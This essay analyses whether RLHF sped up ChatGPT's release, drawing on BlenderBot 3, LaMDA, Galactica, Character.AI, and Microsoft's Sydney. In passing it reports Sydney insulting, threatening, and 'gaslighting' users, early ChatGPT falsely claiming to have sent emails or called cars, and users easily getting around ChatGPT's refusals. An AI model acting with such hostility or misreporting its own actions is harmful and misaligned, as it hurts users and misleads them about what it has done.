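Fedus's remark mostly supports Christiano's view. If the main change between OpenAI's previous models and ChatGPT was in the data, then another laboratory could have made a similar change with supervised tuning. But OpenAI has not published a version of ChatGPT trained on the conversational data without reinforcement learning, so the remark doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of reinforcement learning. Some of the data also consisted of preferences. Leike told Heaven that a large group of people had read ChatGPT's responses and said which they preferred.

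Those preferences produced behaviour that nobody had written into the training data. ChatGPT often began a refusal or caveat with "As a language model trained by OpenAI". According to Leike, the team hadn't explicitly put this phrase in, and the model used it because raters ranked it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT had "automatically" learned from the same training to refuse many requests. Habryka would expect this kind of benefit from RLHF. A supervised dataset can also contain refusals, but somebody has to decide which requests to refuse and write the refusals. Agarwal also admitted that users could quite easily get around ChatGPT's refusals.

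### BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Meta put a 175-billion-parameter chatbot on a public web page. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) reported in *BlenderBot 3* that it could search the internet and had a long-term memory, and that Meta had trained it on many tasks. In human evaluations, it did better than existing open-domain chatbots, including Meta's earlier ones. Meta released the weights and code, and planned to keep training the model on its conversations with the public.

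BlenderBot 3 closely resembles the product in Christiano's thought experiment. It was as large as GPT-3, Meta had tuned it for dialogue, and people could try it on a website. But it attracted far less attention than ChatGPT, so putting a chat interface on a large tuned model was evidently not enough to draw that much interest.

BlenderBot 3 fits Christiano's view that weak base models held earlier chatbots back, and it doesn't show that the lack of reinforcement learning was the problem. Meta built it on OPT, which did much worse than LLaMA when Wang and colleagues gave both the same tuning. BlenderBot 3 is also weak evidence about usefulness, because a chatbot can beat other open-domain chatbots at conversation and still be bad at programming or drafting a letter.

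Two of LaMDA's co-authors, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left Google and founded Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented or famous characters. The company opened a public beta in 2022. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that people seemed impressed with Character.AI and guessed that it relied on prompts and on fine-tuning with role-play dialogue, but added that the underlying models might have had RLHF to keep them in character.

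The case is weak evidence for either side because there is no public description of the early training. If the guess was right, a chatbot trained only with supervised learning could attract a following before ChatGPT appeared. But it would have done so as entertainment, and users who want to talk to a fictional villain will tolerate behaviour that would be unacceptable in a search engine.

### Sydney as evidence

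Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, began insulting users in February 2023. Habryka thought it was the missing test of whether a chatbot could succeed without RLHF, because it ran on a very strong model. He argued that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and ended up with an "economically unviable" product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

He relied on a guess by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Willison's *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* summarises the guess: Branwen thought that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI before the RLHF that went into ChatGPT, then rushed it out to beat Google. Willison had similar suspicions but made clear that this was speculation.

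Branwen also proposed a mechanism. A model that has only imitated good conversations has seldom seen one go wrong, so it hasn't learned how to recover. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of becoming hostile at each turn and then stays hostile. After three turns, 6 percent of conversations would be hostile, and after 20, 33 percent would be. If the model had an even chance of recovering at each later turn, fewer than 4 percent would be hostile at any given turn, however long the conversations lasted.

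Branwen was right about the base model. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that in the summer of 2022 OpenAI had shown the company a model much more powerful than GPT-3.5, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using an early version of it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly because the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses.

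So Sydney had probably received less tuning than OpenAI thought it needed. It is still unclear whether it had received any RLHF. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI for the project, mentioned fine-tuning, simulated conversations and automatic classification, but not reinforcement learning. On 1 March 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Bing team, wrote that the chatbot's new modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this as a sign that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF before. That is a reasonable reading, but Parakhin could also have meant that the modes differed in how much fine-tuning and RLHF they had received. OpenAI told Heaven only that the model behind Bing "incorporates advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5" and that Microsoft had customised it for search.

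Schulman's recollections are a bigger problem for Habryka's argument. He told Patel that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 had used OpenAI's whole instruction-following system, the company's main reinforcement learning effort. These versions were often very good, but they were unreliable and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". An early GPT-4 could evidently behave strangely even with RLHF, so Sydney's behaviour alone doesn't show that it was trained without RLHF.

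Microsoft had also intended some of Sydney's character. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Parakhin said that his team had worked hard on the personality. He had learned from his earlier work on Alice, a digital assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because this draws people in. He had an obvious reason to describe an embarrassment as partly deliberate, and he presumably never wanted the chatbot to threaten anyone. But OpenAI had rewarded nearly the opposite manner in ChatGPT, so the two chatbots would have sounded different even if both companies had used the same algorithm.

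The chatbot's earlier history confuses matters further, because accounts of it are hard to reconcile. The encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)* traces the codename to experiments in India in late 2020 and dates the first tests with an early GPT-4 to the winter of 2022. Parakhin told Latent Space that the first version had used Turing-Megatron, a model Microsoft developed with Nvidia, and recalled users complaining that the chatbot was "gaslighting" them. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), published in Fortune, reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the new Bing launched. Yet in early 2023 Parakhin had claimed that Sydney ran in several markets for a year without a single complaint of this type. It is therefore uncertain which model the unhappy users had met. If it was Turing-Megatron, Sydney's hostility can't have been due only to a missing stage in GPT-4's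 training.

Parakhin said in 2023 that the system lost track of who had said what in long conversations. If a user was rude for several turns, the model started to predict the user's next message instead of replying to it. The team hadn't noticed because most test users had stopped after one to three turns. Microsoft's quickest fix was to limit the length of conversations, at one point to five turns.

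This is compatible with Branwen's mechanism, since short conversations would look fine under it too. But fixing that problem doesn't require reinforcement learning. A company can let the chatbot talk, find the conversations where it went wrong, have people write what it should have said, and add the corrections to the supervised data. Google's crowdworkers had corrected LaMDA's factual claims in much this way. The work takes time, and Microsoft had not given itself enough.

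Habryka's prediction about the fix was more accurate than his claim about the product. By March 2023, Microsoft was using RLHF in at least some of the chatbot's modes. But "economically unviable" was too strong, because Microsoft kept the chatbot online throughout, and by then about 90 percent of its users could choose between the new modes.

The inference supports only a narrower claim, that a hurried release of a powerful and lightly tuned model can go badly wrong in public and that short tests may not reveal the problem. This does count in Habryka's favour, since a company without RLHF might well have been in a hurry too. But we can't infer from it how a carefully tuned chatbot without reinforcement learning would have done on the same base model. LaMDA was carefully tuned, but Google had not opened it to the general public when Thoppilan and colleagues described it, and its base model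 was much weaker than GPT-4.

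## What delayed public release, and how long the delay might have been without RLHF

Google demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and had still not made it generally available when ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that public release was delayed by more than the difficulty of working out how to build a chatbot. But Google said it was holding LaMDA back for safety, and RLHF can make a model's output safer, so a better training method might also have made the company more willing to release it.

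### Why Google held LaMDA back

When Google announced LaMDA, it said it hoped to make Assistant, Search and Workspace more conversational (9to5Google, 2023). The Wall Street Journal later reported why the public saw so little of LaMDA, in an article that Fox Business also ran as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

Daniel De Freitas had started the chatbot, then called Meena, as a side project around 2018. His team wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

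De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer kept asking Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant, and later to put up a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve the demo. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI. Shazeer later said they had decided they would have "more luck launching stuff as a startup".

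Google did not deny holding the chatbot back. A spokesman said a research prototype was far from a reliable product that people could safely use every day, and that Google had to be more careful than a small startup. According to Gizmodo (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, who headed the company's AI work, warned employees after ChatGPT came out that releasing such models too quickly could damage Google's reputation.

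Unlike OpenAI, Google had a search advertising business, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives were also worried about that business.

Public disputes had made Google's executives more nervous. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said Google had considered releasing a version of the model in May 2022 and dropped the plan after his claims caused controversy inside the company. Google had fired Lemoine, so he wasn't a neutral witness, and much of the Journal's account comes from unnamed sources.

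Google quickly became less cautious after ChatGPT's launch. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after the launch, it announced that it was testing Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. It said there was a lot of excitement about such products and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Tools built on LaMDA had sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist, and executives admitted that accuracy was still a problem.

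Google said LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, but the model probably changed less in those ten weeks than the competition did. This is the best evidence that the obstacle at Google had been unwillingness to release the model. Habryka's side can still reply that Google had just learned from ChatGPT how many mistakes the public would forgive, and that people may have forgiven them partly because RLHF had made ChatGPT polite.

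### Three days of Galactica

Meta was more willing to release models, but this backfired in November 2022, when its researchers put up a demo of Galactica, a language model trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised it as able to summarise literature, write encyclopedia articles and solve mathematical problems. VentureBeat (2023) recounted that it also wrote plausible falsehoods, some of them highly offensive.

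The team took the Galactica demo down after three days, on 17 November, less than two weeks before ChatGPT's launch. In its announcement, reprinted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback and offered the models to researchers, but gave no reason for the pause. A year later, Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that the company had wanted to make sure the demo didn't mislead people into using it. She said that people had expected a product when Galactica was a research project, and that Meta had probably misjudged those expectations.

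A member of the Galactica team was blunter in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He wrote that the eight-person team had been overstretched and had released "a base model without checks". The team had also wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, because these would be useful for instruction tuning and RLHF. So a group outside OpenAI did try to collect users' requests, which the FLAN and T0 teams had never done. But the idea may well have come from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, published eight months earlier.

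Galactica shows that releasing an untuned model can get a company into trouble, which neither Christiano nor Habryka would dispute, but not that tuning has to include reinforcement learning. ChatGPT also made things up, yet it stayed online. Besides its training, it had the advantage of being presented more modestly. OpenAI introduced it as a free research preview meant to reveal its weaknesses, while Meta had invited scientists to rely on Galactica.

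The episode also made Meta more careful. When the company released its LLaMA models in February 2023, it required researchers to fill out a form to get access. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, explained that people had thrown "vitriol" at the company the last time it made a language model available to everyone. A lab that released a poor chatbot in 2022 could therefore have set back its next attempt.

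### Safe enough to release, or easy enough to use

OpenAI began selling the FeedME models, which were trained without PPO, in January 2022, and customers could build products on them. These sales are evidence against the claim that no company would have dared to release a public chatbot without RLHF. RLHF may still help explain ChatGPT's timing if it made a chatbot safe enough to offer to the public.

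But selling a model to developers is less risky than letting everyone talk to it. One forum commenter pointed out that OpenAI had long disallowed most interesting uses of chatbots. If OpenAI did this because it didn't trust the models in open conversation, the restriction supports Habryka's view. It could also have been general caution, as in 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it.

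The other explanation is that ChatGPT became popular because it was free and had a chat interface. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model for ChatGPT had been on the company's API for about ten months. He had expected somebody else to build a chatbot with it, and OpenAI eventually built one itself because nobody else would.

Altman was speaking loosely, because the first instruction-following GPT-3.5 model didn't reach the API until March 2022 and was trained without PPO or ChatGPT's conversational data. If OpenAI forbade most chatbots, the fact that developers didn't build one is weak evidence that the model wasn't good enough.

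Both explanations have to fit what people could actually use at the time.

| Product | Available from | Public chat page | Base model at GPT-3.5's level | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | No | Yes | No |
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| Character.AI | 2022 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

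Neither BlenderBot 3, which had a chat page, nor text-davinci-002, which had a strong base model, became widely popular. No one is known to have offered a public chat page with a GPT-3.5 model trained without PPO, which would settle the argument. The failures before November 2022 are compatible with Christiano's view that people were waiting for a good model in a convenient form, but they don't rule out that PPO was also needed.

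The people who made ChatGPT did not expect it to be a breakthrough. The day before the launch, they described it to MIT Technology Review as an incremental update to InstructGPT (*ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from*, 2023). Employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

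This somewhat supports the interface as the explanation. OpenAI's staff had used models trained with RLHF for a long time, and if the improvement in quality had been spectacular, some of them should have guessed higher. But they could also see the chat interface and didn't foresee its effect.

OpenAI's schedule suggests that RLHF did not delay ChatGPT's release in 2022. The company already had the method, and Schulman's team had been building the chat assistant since early that year. Schulman told Patel that friends and family had been using it "for a while" as the team considered a public release. ChatGPT's engineering manager said in The Pragmatic Engineer that engineers started on the product in the summer.

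Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reported that in mid-November an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, which confused some of them because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4. If the company could do this in two weeks, it could presumably have done it some months earlier. It is much harder to say whether it would have given the same order for a chatbot trained without RLHF.

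### Ten billion dollars and one to four weeks

Christiano and Habryka both put numbers on ChatGPT's effect, and it is easy to mistake these for estimates of what RLHF contributed.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. The figure happens to match the reported size of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, but he meant the total effect. After reading that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

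Christiano first thought the $10 billion figure was far too high. But Habryka was defining investment in AI very broadly and put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was probably willing to accept that figure. He guessed that such an increase would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

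More broadly, he thought human-level AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT. Habryka expected money drawn in by ChatGPT to speed up AI progress perhaps three to five times as much as other spending on AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks, though neither man did this calculation.

Neither figure measures the effect of not having RLHF. In Christiano's hypothetical, OpenAI still has RLHF, sells text-davinci-003 and releases GPT-4 a few months later. Without RLHF, the effect would have been smaller than his estimate if OpenAI had released a slightly worse ChatGPT on the same day, but it could have been larger if every later chatbot had been worse too. His estimate, given in weeks, is also about when human-level AI arrives. It doesn't measure how long the public would have waited for a chatbot, which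 could have been many months.

Habryka went on to attribute most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, but that is the claim in dispute, so the $10 billion can't be used as evidence for it.

### What Schulman thought in hindsight

Schulman's "decently close" is still the best-informed guess about a ChatGPT made without reinforcement learning. Another of his recollections helps explain it. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a car, which they couldn't do. The team wrote about 30 examples in which the model explained that it couldn't do such things, and the model generalized this to abilities the examples didn't mention.

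This fault would have embarrassed OpenAI in public, and 30 written examples apparently helped fix it, though the model had probably also been through other training by then. Habryka's worry about control therefore seems less serious for this kind of error, although teaching a model not to insult people may be harder.

A web summary quotes Schulman as saying that, with full hindsight, "a few people" could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. The summary wrongly credits the interview to Patel. The quotation seems to come from a later recording, made after Schulman had joined the company Thinking Machines. Daily.dev's description of that 51-minute conversation mentions a discussion of what it would have taken to build ChatGPT earlier with full hindsight. The exact wording is second-hand, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

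If Schulman did say it, the qualifier "full hindsight" matters, because he was in an excellent position to build a chatbot early and didn't see the point. He had told Patel in 2024 that GPT-2, from 2019, hadn't convinced him that language models would change everything, and that he moved his team to them only after GPT-3.

Later experiments with old models support the same conclusion. In March 2023, Databricks tuned GPT-J, a public model from May 2021, on the Alpaca examples. Willison (2023) wrote that the result felt much more like ChatGPT than the raw model had. So something a little like ChatGPT was possible with a model from 2021, though not with the data available then.

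People have taken the remark about 2018 to mean that ChatGPT was overdue. It could equally mean that laboratories were held back by not knowing what to build. In that case, the safety researchers who supplied that knowledge mattered a great deal, and removing them would have caused a longer delay than removing RLHF.

### Three scenarios

For each scenario below, the question is when the public would have gotten a free chatbot that was useful for everyday tasks and attracted a mass audience. In reality this happened on 30 November 2022. The table lists the steps that would have been missing and the closest real event to each.

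| What is different | Missing step | Nearest real event |
|---|---|---|
| No RLHF, but OpenAI collects demonstrations | Improve the model without PPO | OpenAI sells a FeedME model based on GPT-3.5, March 2022 |
| | Release a less reliable chatbot | Microsoft launches the Bing chatbot, February 2023 |
| No safety researchers at OpenAI | Tune a model on instructions | Natural Instructions, April 2021 |
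| | Collect users' requests | Galactica demo, November 2022 |
| | Have people write an assistant's answers | Open Assistant, April 2023 |
| OpenAI has RLHF but never releases ChatGPT | Combine instructions with dialogue | Google adds some dialogue to the Flan data, October 2022 |
| | Open a chatbot to the public | Google announces Bard, February 2023 |

Several of these events happened partly because of OpenAI's work, so they can only suggest dates. The ranges below are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably move them by several months.

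If OpenAI had collected demonstrations but not used RLHF, public release might have been delayed by zero to six months, putting it between November 2022 and May 2023. OpenAI had a working substitute for PPO before the chat project was far along. Schulman wanted several rounds of editing and retraining, and if each took six weeks, four rounds would take about half a year. The team could have done them during 2022, in the time it actually spent on reinforcement learning, so there might have been no delay.

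Without RLHF, a delay would most likely have come from OpenAI hesitating, just after Galactica, to release a chatbot that went wrong more often. But GPT-4 had already finished training and was a much better base model, and Microsoft was soon willing to release a chatbot with serious faults. If OpenAI had also been unable to use human ratings, it would have had to rely on people writing and editing answers, which might have added another three months to the upper end of the estimated delay.

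**Without safety researchers at OpenAI, the release might have come six to 18 months later, between mid-2023 and mid-2024.** Instruction tuning itself would have been delayed little, since other groups were publishing it in the spring of 2021. Collecting the data is the slow part. OpenAI's alignment team needed about eight months after the GPT-3 paper to get its first instruction-following models onto the API, and it took another year for them to become the default. If Schulman's team had begun its chat project in early 2022 without contractors, instructions for them or customer requests, an extra eight months of work would have moved the release to the summer of 2023.

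The delay could have been a little shorter, because Google's LaMDA paper described its method for collecting human ratings. It could also have been much longer if Schulman counts as one of the missing researchers, as Habryka might argue. OpenAI would then have had no instruction-following product to show that customers wanted one, and nobody with a particular reason to start building one. This range assumes that GPT-3 would still have appeared on schedule without the researchers on it who were motivated by safety.

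**If OpenAI had developed RLHF but never released ChatGPT, a public chatbot like it would probably have arrived two to 18 months later, between February 2023 and mid-2024.** Google announced a chatbot only ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so it must already have been close to having one. But it was reacting to ChatGPT, and without that pressure February 2023 is about the earliest one could expect. Google had several times refused its own researchers' requests to release a chatbot, and it still had to combine its dialogue and instruction models, a step that took OpenAI most of a year. A startup would have been more willing to release one, as Character.AI was, but Character.AI focused on entertainment.

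Public release could also have come much earlier if Google had decided differently. If Lemoine was right about the plans for May 2022, Google came close to releasing a version of LaMDA six months before ChatGPT. That version would probably have been less useful than ChatGPT for practical tasks, so it might not have drawn the same audience, but other companies would have had to respond to it.

Much of the disagreement over RLHF depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. If the company would have released a somewhat worse chatbot anyway, the delay would have been a few months at most. If it would have been too worried about the chatbot's behaviour to release it, the public would have had to wait for Google, Meta or a startup to release one, and they faced the same technical problem and in most cases had more to lose.
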